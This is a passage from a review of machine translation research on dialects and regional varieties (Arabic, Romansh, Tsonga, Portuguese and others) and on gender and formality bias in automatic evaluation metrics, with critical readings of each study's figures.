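Google's service was better than NLLB at translating Standard Arabic into English but worse at translating Egyptian, Iraqi, Moroccan and Tunisian Arabic. Google's score on Moroccan was 41% of its score on Standard Arabic, while NLLB's was 80%. The gap between Standard Arabic and a dialect therefore depends on the system as well as the dialect, and choosing between these two systems by their Standard Arabic scores would have meant using the worse one for Moroccan.

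The Arabic test texts come from religious, media and spoken sources, so the score differences between varieties may partly reflect the type of text. The Omani scores are very close to those for Standard Arabic in both directions, so the Omani texts were probably close to Standard Arabic.

The researchers also looked for what predicts the gap. They expected better translations for varieties whose speakers are richer, more numerous or better educated. Population and a national index of human development had almost no correlation with translation scores, and wealth per person had a weak one (0.31), only for translation into English. These statistics exist only for whole countries, so the researchers left out varieties such as Kven, a minority form of Finnish.

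The best predictor was similarity in vocabulary to the best-performing variety of the language. To measure it, they ranked the 100 most frequent words in each variety and compared the rankings:

*s* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a word's two ranks and *n* is 100. Identical rankings give 1. The correlation between similarity and translation score was 0.69 into English and 0.48 from English. The paper's text describes the link as stronger from English, but its table shows the opposite, so only the existence of the link is secure.

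Better systems often had larger gaps between dialects. Google's service outscored NLLB and OPUS-MT on Mandarin, but it was the only one of the three with a statistically significant difference between its scores on the mainland and Taiwanese varieties. Extra training on Low German text improved OPUS-MT's translation from Low German into English, but its translation into Low German stayed poor.

### Newer systems reading dialect

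Later studies show smaller losses, although most of them tested small models or tasks other than translation. Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, used recordings and transcripts of people from across Japan who had put standard sentences into their own dialects, 20 in all. Four LLMs with between 3 and 8 billion parameters translated the dialect and standard versions into English. The researchers defined robustness as

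robustness = score from dialect / score from standard

Llama 3.1 8B had a BLEU score of 0.274 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on one set of standard sentences and 0.230 on the dialect versions, a ratio of 0.84. Across the four models and two sets of sentences, the ratio was between 0.73 and 0.86 for text. BLEURT, which measures meaning more than wording, gave ratios of 0.90 to 0.96. Results were worst for dialects with many words unknown in standard Japanese, such as Tsugaru and Akita in the north of the main island.

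When the models translated speech, the BLEU ratio fell to between 0.64 and 0.78. This comparison is less controlled, because the standard speech was synthetic and the dialect speech came from human speakers.

Dividing a model's dialect score by its standard-speech score makes strong and weak models comparable, but it can make a weak model look better than it is. On one set of recordings, the Japanese model LLM-jp scored 0.206 on standard speech and 0.160 on dialect, a ratio of 0.78. Llama scored 0.295 and 0.206, a ratio of 0.70. Llama is less robust by this measure, even though it translated dialect better.

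The ratios may also overstate the loss. GPT-4o wrote the English references from the standard sentences, so they follow the standard wording, and a translation that captures a nuance found only in the dialect loses points.

The newest evidence for Vietnamese concerns comprehension, which is easier to test than translation but necessary for it. In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) had native speakers or long-term residents rewrite 400 test items in six dialect groups. Ten LLMs then answered questions, recognised emotions and judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their scores were 2.8 percentage points lower on average on the rewritten items, and 6.2 points lower for the dialects around Hue in central Vietnam. They scored slightly higher on the Northern rewrites, which are closest to the written standard, than on the originals.

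Models varied widely around this average. On questions about a passage, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, fell from 38.9 to 17.1 on the Hue group, while GPT-4o fell from 83.2 to 81.6. Part of the loss may come from the rewriting, since reviewers judged that only 72% of the rewrites fully preserved the meaning.

Tran and colleagues also describe two earlier Vietnamese projects that did involve translation. One found that commercial services translated expressions from central dialects poorly. Both found that converting dialect into standard Vietnamese before translating improved the translations, which suggests that the systems failed mainly on unfamiliar words.

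Sharma, Ravikiran and colleagues (2026) treat conversion to the standard language as a task in its own right. Their dataset, *INDIC-DIALECT*, has 13,000 sentence pairs in 11 dialects of Hindi and Odia. Their best method replaces words using a bilingual dictionary, then gives both the result and the original sentence to a model trained on the pairs. It scored 61.3 BLEU from dialect into the standard language. The paper reports two different scores for the same model without the dictionary, 23.36 and 46.5, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

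In the other direction, the best system scored 48.4, against 27.6 without the dictionary. The 48.4 is far higher than the scores for translation into Arabic dialects, but the targets here can be very close to the source. In the paper's sample, the Meerut version of a sentence about cosmic rays is identical to the Hindi, so a system that copied its input would get a perfect score on that sentence.

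Some of the data also look unreliable. In the same sample, the Ganjami version is about a report on climate change instead of cosmic rays. Sharma and colleagues show Gemini and ChatGPT failing on a Ganjami sentence whose reference translation is "Do you like to hike?" Both models produced something about friends, but the sentence contains the Odia word for "friend", so the reference may be wrong.

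The most detailed study of dialects as sources is about Arabic. Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026), in *LQM*, had native speakers mark errors in translations by six LLMs, using television dialogue in seven dialects. Each error costs 1 point if minor, 5 if major and 25 if critical, and the score is

100 × (1 − total cost / number of words)

with a minimum of zero. One major error in a ten-word sentence halves the score, and one critical error brings it to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model overall. Its scores for translation into English ranged from 63.9 for Mauritanian to 79.5 for Palestinian. Between 68% and 92% of all the models' errors in this direction concerned meaning, such as misread names, unknown dialect words and omissions.

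These figures show that current LLMs still make errors of meaning when translating dialect, but not how many of those errors the dialect causes, because the researchers did not also have the models translate the Standard Arabic versions of the same sentences. A model might also mistranslate jokes and half-finished sentences in Standard Arabic.

### What a near-zero score into a dialect means

For "I want to go now", an Iraqi might say *arīd arūḥ hassa*, while the Standard Arabic is *urīdu an adhhaba al-āna*. Arabic script normally leaves out short vowels, so the first words look the same in writing, but no other words match. BLEU counts shared sequences of one to four words, so a perfect Standard Arabic translation would score close to zero against an Iraqi reference.

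Google's score of 3.94 could mean that its translations were in Standard Arabic, that they were simply bad, or that they were good Iraqi spelled differently from the reference, since Iraqi has no agreed spelling. Kantharuban and colleagues favour the first explanation, noting that the models had no training aimed at most of these dialects and would write the standard variety whatever the user wanted.

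Their second metric, which uses a neural network to compare meanings, fits this account. Google's translations scored 0.890 against the Standard Arabic references and 0.860 against the Iraqi ones, a tiny drop compared with the one in BLEU. But the metric barely distinguishes good translations from bad. OPUS-MT scored 0.834 for Standard Arabic with a BLEU score of only 5.72.

If a system always writes the standard variety, its score against a dialect reference depends mostly on how much the dialect resembles the standard. That would explain part of the correlation with shared vocabulary, and it means that a ranking of dialects by these scores reflects their similarity to the standard more than translation quality.

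A label for the target dialect does not necessarily fix the problem. NLLB has labels for regional forms of Arabic, and the researchers used the closest one available, but NLLB scored only 2.82 into Iraqi, even lower than Google. Other near-zero scores come from the scoring method. NLLB scored 0.90 into mainland Mandarin, probably because BLEU counts words and Chinese does not put spaces between them.

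Magdy and colleagues give more direct evidence, because their annotators read the translations. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores. It also shows the share of all six models' combined errors in translations from English that concerned the choice of variety or register.

| Dialect | Gemini 2.5 Pro, into English | Gemini 2.5 Pro, from English | Variety or register errors, from English |
|---|---|---|---|
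| Egyptian | 75.9 | 72.3 | 40.1% |
| Moroccan | 70.3 | 68.6 | 39.6% |
| Palestinian | 79.5 | 67.1 | 58.5% |
| Emirati | 67.1 | 83.1 | 70.6% |
| Mauritanian | 63.9 | 40.9 | 81.5% |

The annotators marked 904 passages as drifting into Standard Arabic and 539 as being in the wrong dialect. Only 31 had the wrong level of formality. Almost all of these were in translations from English. A comparison with Standard Arabic alone would miss the wrong-dialect errors, which made up more than a third of the total.

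The last column shows the makeup of the errors, not their number. Gemini's Emirati translations scored higher than its Egyptian ones even though variety errors made up a larger share of the Emirati total. The automatic metric spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits words into smaller pieces, gave the opposite ranking, with 26.1 for Egyptian and 19.8 for Emirati. A low automatic score for translation into a dialect is therefore weak evidence about both the quality of the translation and the variety it is in.

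### Finding out which variety the system wrote

A better test scores the same output against references in several varieties. Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark with Rumantsch Grischun, Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter*, did this for Romansh, a language with 40,000 to 60,000 speakers in south-eastern Switzerland. Romansh has five regional written standards and a sixth, Rumantsch Grischun, which Heinrich Schmid constructed in the 1980s as a common written form. Official publications use it, but nobody grows up speaking it.

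Professionals translated the same 998 German segments into each of the six varieties. Gemini 2.5 Flash also translated the segments six times, once for each variety, with three example sentences in each prompt. For each requested variety, the table gives the output's chrF score (0 to 100) against that variety's reference translation and its highest score against any of the other five.

| Requested variety | Score against its own reference | Highest score against another reference |
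|---|---|---|
| Rumantsch Grischun | 66.0 | 51.6 (Sursilvan) |
| Sursilvan | 58.7 | 57.0 (Rumantsch Grischun) |
| Sutsilvan | 43.7 | 56.7 (Rumantsch Grischun) |
| Surmiran | 50.1 | 52.3 (Rumantsch Grischun) |
| Puter | 53.8 | 54.6 (Vallader) |
| Vallader | 57.2 | 52.7 (Puter) |

In three of the six rows, the output resembled another variety more than the one requested. These three results are not equally clear, because some varieties are similar to each other. The human Puter and Vallader translations score 58.7 against each other, so a weak Puter translation could easily be slightly closer to the Vallader reference. Similarly, the human Surmiran translation scores 54.8 against Rumantsch Grischun.

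The problem is clearest for Sutsilvan, which has the fewest speakers. Gemini's Sutsilvan output scores 56.7 against Rumantsch Grischun, while the human Sutsilvan translation scores 48.3, so the output is much closer to Rumantsch Grischun than real Sutsilvan is. Asking for Sutsilvan hardly helped. Gemini scored 43.7 against the Sutsilvan reference when told to write Sutsilvan, and Supertext, a commercial system that writes only Rumantsch Grischun, scored 43.5.

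Elsewhere, the requested variety did make a difference. Gemini scored 57.2 against the Vallader reference when asked for Vallader and 48.5 when asked for Rumantsch Grischun. Vamvas and colleagues conclude that the model has learned something about the varieties but drifts towards those with more text available.

Gemini translated far better from Romansh than into it. Its scores for translation into German ranged from 68.5 for Sutsilvan to 77.7 for Vallader, so a German speaker can use the model to read a letter in Sutsilvan but not to write a reply in it.

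### When the reference is in a neighbouring variety

Many benchmarks have references in only one variety of a language, and researchers use them to evaluate translation for all its speakers. FLORES+, a set of about 2,000 sentences in some 200 languages, includes Tsonga only in its South African form and Chichewa only in its Malawian form. Mozambicans speak the related varieties Xichangana and Mozambican Nyanja. Ali, Mateus and Mangue (2026), in *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation*, had native speakers translate the same sentences into both Mozambican varieties.

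They then compared the spBLEU scores of four systems on translation from Portuguese, querying Google Translate and GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026. NLLB and Google Translate have no separate setting for the Mozambican varieties, so each produced one translation, which the researchers scored against both references. The other two systems produced a separate translation for each variety.

| System | Tsonga | Xichangana | Chichewa | Mozambican Nyanja |
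|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 18.91 | 5.81 | 14.70 | 12.56 |
| Google Translate | 22.42 | 7.11 | 18.16 | 12.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the variety in its prompt | 21.39 | 7.46 | 15.14 | 8.71 |
| NLLB-200 with extra training | 17.50 | 12.85 | 11.06 | 17.89 |

The same Google Translate output scored 22.42 against the Tsonga reference and 7.11 against the Xichangana one. A developer who saw only the first score would think the service worked about as well for Xichangana speakers as for Tsonga speakers.

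The difference in scores may exaggerate how foreign the translation would seem to a reader. Tsonga spelling has *sw* where Xichangana has *sv*. The Tsonga reference contains *sw* 4,191 times and *sv* five times, and the Xichangana one contains *sw* 42 times and *sv* 3,681 times. Many common words, such as *leswi* and *lesvi*, therefore fail to match because of one letter. Changing *sw* to *sv* in Google's output before scoring would show how much of the gap comes from this spelling difference.

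Word division adds to the problem, since the Tsonga reference has *ku famba famba* ("to stroll") where the Xichangana one has *kufambafamba*. The two sets of translators also worked independently, so some differences are just different wordings of the same meaning. Ali and colleagues acknowledge all these reasons for the differences and do not claim that the scores show what a Mozambican reader would accept.

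The prompt for GPT-5.6 Sol described each variety and included an instruction to use Mozambican vocabulary and spelling. Its Xichangana score was still about the same as that of Google Translate, which had no such instruction. Its Mozambican Nyanja scored lower than NLLB's Chichewa output against the same Nyanja reference. Higher scores were possible, since the NLLB model with extra training reached 12.85 in Xichangana and 17.89 in Nyanja. GPT may have written Tsonga, or it may have written poor Xichangana. Scoring its Xichangana output against the Tsonga reference, as Vamvas and colleagues did for Romansh, would show which.

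For the extra training, Ali and colleagues gave the two Mozambican varieties their own labels and supplied 43,662 training examples for Xichangana and 8,164 for Nyanja. This was enough to raise the model's Nyanja score by more than five points. The model got worse at Tsonga and Chichewa, which they interpret as specialisation. But those languages had separate labels too, so learning Mozambican Nyanja need not have made the model worse at Chichewa. All its new Chichewa and Tsonga examples came from Jehovah's Witness publications, and training on such a narrow range of text may have damaged its general ability.

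### European and Brazilian Portuguese

Machine translation can also be worse for a variety with millions of speakers and plenty of text than for its larger neighbour. FRMT, a small benchmark that Google released in 2022, has Wikipedia text with separate reference translations for Brazil and Portugal, and for mainland China and Taiwan. Kantharuban and colleagues used it to test Portuguese. Google's service scored 57.09 from English into Brazilian Portuguese and 40.41 into European Portuguese. Into English, it scored 57.96 from Brazilian Portuguese and 48.08 from European Portuguese.

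The larger gap in translation from English is consistent with a system that writes Brazilian Portuguese by default, but BLEU can't confirm this because a Brazilian word and a mistranslation both fail to match the European reference. Counting words that differ by country, such as *autocarro* (Portugal) and *ônibus* (Brazil) for "bus", would show the variety more directly. The same study included eight varieties of Spanish only in its speech recognition tests, so it does not show whether the service would write *sos* or *eres* ("you are") for an Argentinian reader.

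Two 2026 benchmarks from Lisbon cover newer models but do not test translation from another language. *ALBA* (Vieira, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) has 800 questions about European Portuguese, on topics from grammar to tongue twisters. The questions closest to translation ask a model to convert Brazilian sentences into European Portuguese, such as *Valeu, cara. A gente leva ele junto* ("Thanks, man. We'll take him along"). The vocabulary, the pronoun and its position would all normally change in Portugal. A model could do this well when asked and still write Brazilian Portuguese when translating an English email.

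In *P3B3*, Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026) tested which variety of Portuguese models use when nobody specifies one. They wrote 74 Portuguese conversations of two to six questions on everyday subjects such as transport and shopping, with no hint of the country. Gemini 3 Flash rated each answer from 0 (Brazilian) to 100 (European).

| Model | No variety specified | European Portuguese requested |
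|---|---|---|
| Sabiá-4 (built for Brazilian Portuguese) | 8.1 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.2 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 99.8 |
| AMALIA 9B (built for European Portuguese) | 91.2 | 95.9 |

Most of the 20 models leaned towards Brazilian Portuguese when neither variety was requested, as expected from the larger amount of Brazilian text online. Newer and larger models were more balanced and mostly wrote European Portuguese when asked. Gemini 3 Flash rated its own answers, but a separate classifier gave it almost the same scores (63.1 and 99.3), so bias towards its own answers is unlikely to explain its results. A score near 50 isn't necessarily good, because answers that mix the two varieties could also produce it.

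The defaults may not carry over to translation. A model that answers a question chooses its own words, but a translator has to express what the source contains, and some English sentences would have the same translation in both varieties. The ability to follow a request is more likely to carry over, since both tasks require the same knowledge of European vocabulary and grammar.

Models that only partly followed the request for European Portuguese in their first answer also tended to drift towards Brazilian Portuguese in later ones. If the same happens in translation, someone using a model to translate a long document in instalments would need to repeat the request each time.

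## Checks on the measuring tools

Most of the results so far depend on software that evaluates translations. One program identifies whether an Italian job title is masculine, another scores a dialect translation, and an LLM rates how formal a message sounds. A mistake by one of these tools looks like a fault in the translation system, so several studies have compared the tools with human judgement.

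### Reading gender from a translation

WinoMT's software matches each English job title to a word in the translation and identifies that word's gender. Chiara Manna, Argentina Anna Rescigno and Eva Vanmassenhove tested it on Italian in a paper in the 2026 EAMT workshop volume. Llama2 and TowerInstruct translated the same 500 WinoMT sentences, and a linguist labelled every job title as masculine, feminine or unknown, judging only by the article and the noun. "Unknown" was mainly for forms such as *l'assistente* ("the assistant"), which can refer to a man or a woman.

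The researchers compared these labels with those from the WinoMT software and Qwen3-8B, a small open LLM. They gave Qwen either instructions alone or instructions plus three example phrases for each label.

| Labelling method | Llama2 translations: accuracy | Llama2 translations: F1 on "unknown" | TowerInstruct translations: accuracy | TowerInstruct translations: F1 on "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
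| WinoMT software | 92% | 0.67 | 88% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, instructions only | 90% | 0.40 | 91% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B, with examples | 92% | 0.50 | 92% | 0.57 |

All the methods identified masculine and feminine forms well, with F1 scores of 0.90 or more. They did worse on "unknown", where the two tools failed in opposite ways.

The WinoMT software used the label "unknown" too often. The published error rates imply that it gave this label to about 76 of TowerInstruct's 500 translations. In about 35 of these, the linguist could identify the gender, but the software had matched the wrong word or analysed the grammar incorrectly. In the other 41 or so, the Italian showed no gender, which is usually not a mistake. WinoMT counts every "unknown" as a mistake, so it marked about 15% of TowerInstruct's translations wrong, many of them undeservedly.

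Minimal Pair Accuracy falls more, because one "unknown" makes the whole pair fail. A perfect system that also got 15% "unknown" labels in Italian would score at most 85% if those labels fell in the same pairs, and only 70% if they all fell in different ones. The software also missed a visible gender in about 7% of TowerInstruct's translations but 3% of Llama2's, so the scores slightly understate TowerInstruct's lead.

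Qwen's mistake was assigning a gender to words that don't show one. Without examples, it did this for about 44 of the 60 such phrases in Llama2's translations and 38 of the 55 in TowerInstruct's. Its written explanations for *l'assistente* were inconsistent. In one, it equated *l'* with *la*, although *l'* also replaces the masculine article. In another, it treated the ending *-e* as a sign of the feminine, although many masculine nouns also end in *-e*. Adding examples corrected some labels but made others wrong.

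Replacing the software with Qwen would therefore change a system's score even if its translations stayed the same. For Llama2, the number of "unknown" labels would fall from about 56 to 20. Qwen would assign a gender to the other 36 translations, and about half of those labels would match the pronoun by chance, raising accuracy by three or four points. In the tests with "they", which leave out translations without a detectable gender, Qwen would make the masculine default look stronger, since most of its wrong labels were masculine.

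The comparison covers one language and one LLM, and only one linguist supplied the correct labels. Relying on a single linguist matters less than usual because the labels follow from Italian grammar and leave little room for opinion.

### Labelling by hand

*ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) sets out rules for labelling gender by hand in English–Italian translations. Annotators use the context to tag each English word for a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous. In Italian they tag only words whose form shows a gender. A masculine form always counts as masculine, even if a speaker might mean it as a generic. Each person also has a number, which links the English words for that person to the Italian ones.

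These rules separate gender errors, made when the English states a person's gender, from the gender a system uses by default when the English leaves it open. A linguist applied the rules to TowerInstruct and mBART translations of sentences from TED talks.

| Gender in English | Gender in Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous | Feminine | 35 | 29 |
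| Feminine | Masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Masculine | Feminine | 0 | 2 |

The two models made 86% and 88% of the ambiguous people masculine, counting only those to whom they gave a gender. But mBART turned three times as many women into men as the other model did. The numbering also shows when a model changes a person's gender within a sentence. In "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice", TowerInstruct made the same "you" feminine in one clause (*asciutta*) and masculine in the next (*bravo*).

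Rescigno and colleagues also report precision and recall, which are harder to interpret. Italian usually omits subject pronouns, so many tagged English words have no counterpart to compare. TowerInstruct's 48.6% recall for masculine forms therefore doesn't mean that it misgendered half the men. Labelling by hand is slow, so ConGA is more practical for checking automatic tools than for testing dozens of systems.

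### Quality metrics that score masculine forms higher

Developers mostly rely on quality metrics and rarely count gendered words. They particularly use quality estimation metrics, which score a translation without a human reference. Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested 11 of these for gender bias. Seven were neural networks trained to score translations, including Google's MetricX and several versions of CometKiwi, a relative of COMET. The other four were LLMs prompted to give a score.

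The test used English sentences that leave a person's gender open, each with two professional translations that differ only in gender. For each pair, the researchers calculated

ratio = score of the feminine translation / score of the masculine translation

For a fair metric, the ratio between the scores of the masculine and feminine translations would average 1. Most metrics scored the masculine translation significantly higher than the feminine one in most languages. Larger versions of CometKiwi favored masculine translations more strongly than smaller ones did. Most metrics also scored gender-neutral translations lower than gendered ones, although the English sentences did not specify gender.

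MetricX came closest to equal scores. Zaranis and colleagues suggest this is because its training included artificial examples in which reference translations always received a perfect score. It may therefore recognise a reference and be less sensitive to small differences.

The researchers then used sentences that state the person's gender, so one translation is right and the other wrong. A metric made an error if it scored the wrong translation at least as high as the right one. The last column shows the error rate for women divided by the error rate for men. The figures are averages over eight languages.

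| Metric | Error rate | Errors on women ÷ errors on men |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 |
| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.81 |
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 1.13 |

Mistral 7B looks fair in the last column and had one of the ratios closest to 1 on the ambiguous sentences (0.996). But it gave both versions the same score in 85% of cases when the gender cue was in the previous sentence. A metric that ignores gender will pass the ambiguous test but be useless when gender matters, so both tests are necessary.

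When the gender cue was in the previous sentence, the researchers gave the metrics that sentence as well. The metrics compare a source text with a translation, so NLLB was used to translate the added sentence. This cut CometKiwi 22's error rate from 28% to 19%, mainly on sentences about men, and its ratio of errors on women to errors on men rose from 0.84 to 6.68. NLLB may have used masculine forms in the translated context, which would have biased the metric towards them.

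Filandrianos, Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025), in *GAMBIT+*, repeated the ambiguous test on a much larger scale, using texts from the GAMBIT dataset. The texts cover every occupation in the international classification ISCO-08. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated them into 11 languages with the worker as one gender, then, in a separate session, produced a second version meant to differ only in gender. A newer Claude model checked a tenth of the pairs and found no other difference in 87% of those for Icelandic, the lowest share, and 98% for Portuguese, the highest. The researchers reviewed about 100 of the pairs it had rejected and found most of them acceptable.

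Ten metrics from the 2025 WMT contest scored the translations, and all gave the two versions significantly different scores. The size of the difference is hard to compare between metrics. Filandrianos and colleagues divide each metric's average difference by the range of its scores, but for UvA-MT the result is 104%. An average difference can't be larger than the full range of individual scores, so the ranges probably come from averages.

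The researchers ranked occupations by the average advantage the metrics gave the masculine. Every metric scored the masculine higher for all of the top ten, which include plumbers and ships' engineers. The metrics disagreed on the bottom ten, which include midwives, child care workers and fashion models. MetricX-25-QE scored the feminine higher for all ten, while baseCOMET still scored the masculine higher for eight. MetricX-25-QE mostly follows stereotypes and baseCOMET mostly defaults to the masculine, the same two faults that WinoMT distinguishes in translation systems.

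### How a metric passes its bias on

Developers use quality estimation to remove bad sentence pairs from training data collected on the web. In one example, Zaranis and colleagues discarded every English–Italian pair that CometKiwi 23 XXL scored below 0.8. This kept 75% of the masculine translations and 63% of the feminine ones, although the two groups differed only in gender.

For example, suppose the training data contain 1,000 translations of "teacher", 520 feminine and 480 masculine, and the filter keeps 328 of the feminine and 360 of the masculine. A system that always picks the most likely form would then use the masculine every time instead of the feminine. The effect would be smaller in real web data if most translations scored well above or well below the threshold.

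Some systems also use a metric to choose between candidate translations. When the candidates are almost equally good, even a slight scoring advantage for masculine forms can determine which one is chosen. If every candidate is masculine, however, the output will be masculine regardless of the metric.

To test this, Zaranis and colleagues had TowerInstruct write 50 candidate translations for each ambiguous sentence. They measured the gap between feminine and masculine forms in the output, where a negative number means more masculine forms. The gap was −45.7 without a metric, −46.8 when they used CometKiwi 22 to choose the translation, and −43.5 when they used CometKiwi 23 XXL. Translation quality improved with both metrics. They conclude that a biased metric made the system more biased and a fairer one made it less biased.

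This conclusion doesn't fit their earlier results. CometKiwi 23 XXL had the stronger masculine preference of the two on ambiguous sentences, yet it produced the less masculine output. The changes are also only one or two points, so chance or other differences between the metrics could explain them. The evidence that metrics distort data filtering is therefore stronger than the evidence that they distort the choice between candidates.

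### Correcting a metric's score

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, try to remove the bias without retraining the metric. An LLM looks for words that affect gender and writes masculine, feminine and neutral versions of the translation. The metric scores each version. If the source leaves gender open, the difference between the highest and lowest scores, *b*, measures the metric's bias on that sentence. The LLM also gives its own quality score, and the two scores are combined:

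final score = *w* × LLM score + (1 − *w*) × metric score, where *w* = 5*b* / (1 + 5*b*)

If the metric gives all versions the same score, *b* and *w* are zero and the final score is the metric's own. If it instead gives the masculine version 0.86, the feminine 0.82 and the neutral 0.80, then *b* is 0.06 and *w* is 0.23. If the LLM then gives every version 0.90, the final scores are 0.87 for the masculine and 0.84 for the feminine, which shrinks the gap between them by 23%.

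FairQE raised CometKiwi 22's average ratio of feminine to masculine scores from 0.985 to 0.994. It also helped when the source stated the gender. In Hindi, CometKiwi 22 scored the correct gender higher in 74.0% of sentences, up from 55.3%. Neutral translations still scored lower than gendered ones in all three languages tested.

FairQE also agreed better with human ratings of overall quality than CometKiwi 22 alone, with an average correlation of 0.81 versus 0.74 in English–German. An LLM that only listed translation errors reached 0.83, but it had a larger masculine preference, with an average ratio of 0.971. Jang and colleagues used a single commercial LLM. Calling it several times per sentence would be expensive for a developer filtering millions of sentences.

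### Automatic judges of formality and honorifics

Many languages have no marker of register comparable to a feminine ending for gender, so researchers increasingly ask LLMs to rate register. *A Universal Vibe* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's formality ratings with a fluent speaker's on 30 texts per language. The texts were sentences completed by an LLM, not translations.

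| Language | Correlation between GPT-4o-mini and a person | Correlation between two people |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.80 | not measured |
| English | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Hebrew | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.37 | not measured |

In English, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a human rater almost as well as two human raters agreed with each other. In Hebrew, it agreed with a human rater less well than a second human rater did. Russian had only one human rater, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o-mini is bad at Russian or Russian formality is hard to judge. The Russian estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.64, because it is based on only 30 texts.

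The average scores were within 0.1 of the human averages on a scale from 0 to 1, so a formality score averaged over hundreds of translations is more trustworthy than a score for one. The wording of the prompt also matters, since scores from two rephrased prompts correlated with the original scores at only 0.77.

Honorifics are easier to check when the grammar marks them in a fixed place. In Korean, "I'm going" can be *ga* among friends, *gayo* in ordinary polite speech and *gamnida* in formal speech. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Korean replies by in-car assistants and found that LLM judges often confused the polite and formal levels. The researchers added a program that checks the ending of every sentence, rejects a reply if any ending belongs to the wrong level, and sends the rest to the LLM judge. Agreement with human judges rose from 0.69 to 0.94.

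The gain in agreement depended on the judge. For the most formal level, it was 0.52 with GPT-5-mini but only 0.09 with DeepSeek-V3.1. The check covers only politeness towards the listener, not respect for people the reply mentions. The same combination might help with Italian gender, where a list of nouns that have one form for both genders could correct an LLM that labels *l'assistente* feminine.

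### Spelling that varies from writer to writer

Swiss German has no standard spelling, which makes dialect translations hard to score. Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography*, had native speakers rate translations from English into the dialects of Bern and Zurich, produced by ten systems for each dialect. They compared these ratings with scores from six existing metrics.

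The metrics were more accurate for whole systems than for single sentences. Across the ten systems, COMET-22's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.90 in both dialects, and BLEU's at 0.73 in Bernese and 0.59 in Zurich German. For single sentences, the rank correlation was never above 0.23. Even for whole systems, the metrics gave the higher score to the system people rated lower in a quarter to a third of the pairs. The researchers had chosen neural systems that they expected to differ noticeably, so systems of similar quality would be harder still to rank.

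A second test shows how much the metrics depend on spelling. It uses three versions of each sentence, such as these:

- A: *Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige behandlet worde* ("Six members of staff have been treated for injuries")
- B: *Sächs Mitarbeiter sy wäg Verletzige behandlet worde* (the same meaning with different spelling)
- C: *Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige beschtraft worde* ("Six members of staff were punished because of injuries")

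C shares six of A's seven words, while B shares only four. If *s* is a version's score, a metric passes when

|*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>| < min(*s*<sub>A</sub>, *s*<sub>B</sub>) − *s*<sub>C</sub>

so the change of meaning has to cost more than the change of spelling. The existing metrics passed between 12% and 31% of the time.

Aepli and colleagues compare this with a chance rate of 50%, but a metric that scored at random would pass only about one time in six. To pass, it would have to score C lowest, which happens a third of the time, and put C further from the middle score than the middle score is from the top, which happens half the time. BLEU, at 14% and 19%, does no better than chance. COMET-22, at 24% and 31%, does better than chance but still fails more than two thirds of the items.

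Training COMET's underlying language model on 500,000 Swiss German sentences from the web raised the pass rate of the researchers' own version from 22% to 32% in Bernese and from 23% to 35% in Zurich German. Adding artificial typos to the training data helped less, but could be useful for dialects with little written text.

These results cast doubt on the sentence-level scores for other varieties without a fixed spelling, such as Iraqi Arabic. They matter less for Romansh, whose regional varieties have written standards.

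### Objections to the benchmarks

WinoMT takes its stereotypes from US labour statistics, though its target languages are mostly spoken elsewhere. This choice affects only ΔS, the stereotype gap, because gender accuracy and Minimal Pair Accuracy depend on the pronoun alone. The German and Basque adaptations use local figures. GAMBIT+ needs none, because a fair metric should score the masculine and feminine versions of a translation equally, whichever gender mostly does the job.

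A more serious objection is that most tests allow for only two genders. Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove note that Italian writers often avoid gender by rewording a sentence, and labels based on word forms can miss this. WinoMT would therefore count many neutral translations as errors, which is fair where the English has "he" or "she" but not where it has "they". GAMBIT+ compares only masculine and feminine versions, so a metric could pass it and still penalise neutral wording, as most metrics did in the test by Zaranis and colleagues. Tests such as mGeNTE do cover neutral wording.

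Template sentences may exaggerate bias, but they did not in one case where a comparison is possible. TowerInstruct used the masculine for 75% of the people called "they" in the WinoMT sentences. Among people of ambiguous gender in the TED talks, it used the masculine for 86% of those to whom it gave a gender. The two sets differ in other ways, since many of the ambiguous people in the talks are referred to as "I" or "you". Templates remain useful for showing that a system ignores a pronoun, because only controlled pairs change the pronoun and nothing else.

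Most of the tests use English source texts, although the Turkish, Chinese and Basque probes show similar defaults. GAMBIT+ includes Turkish and Finnish sources, and the metrics had a gender gap on those too. The average gap was about 19% of the range with English sources and 13% with Turkish and Finnish ones, which Filandrianos and colleagues tentatively attribute to English marking gender more. A simpler explanation is that UvA-MT, the metric with the 104% gap, was run only on English sources. Adding it to nine metrics that average 13% would raise the average to 22%, more than enough to account for the difference. The Turkish and Finnish texts are also translations from English, so they may not resemble what people write in those languages.

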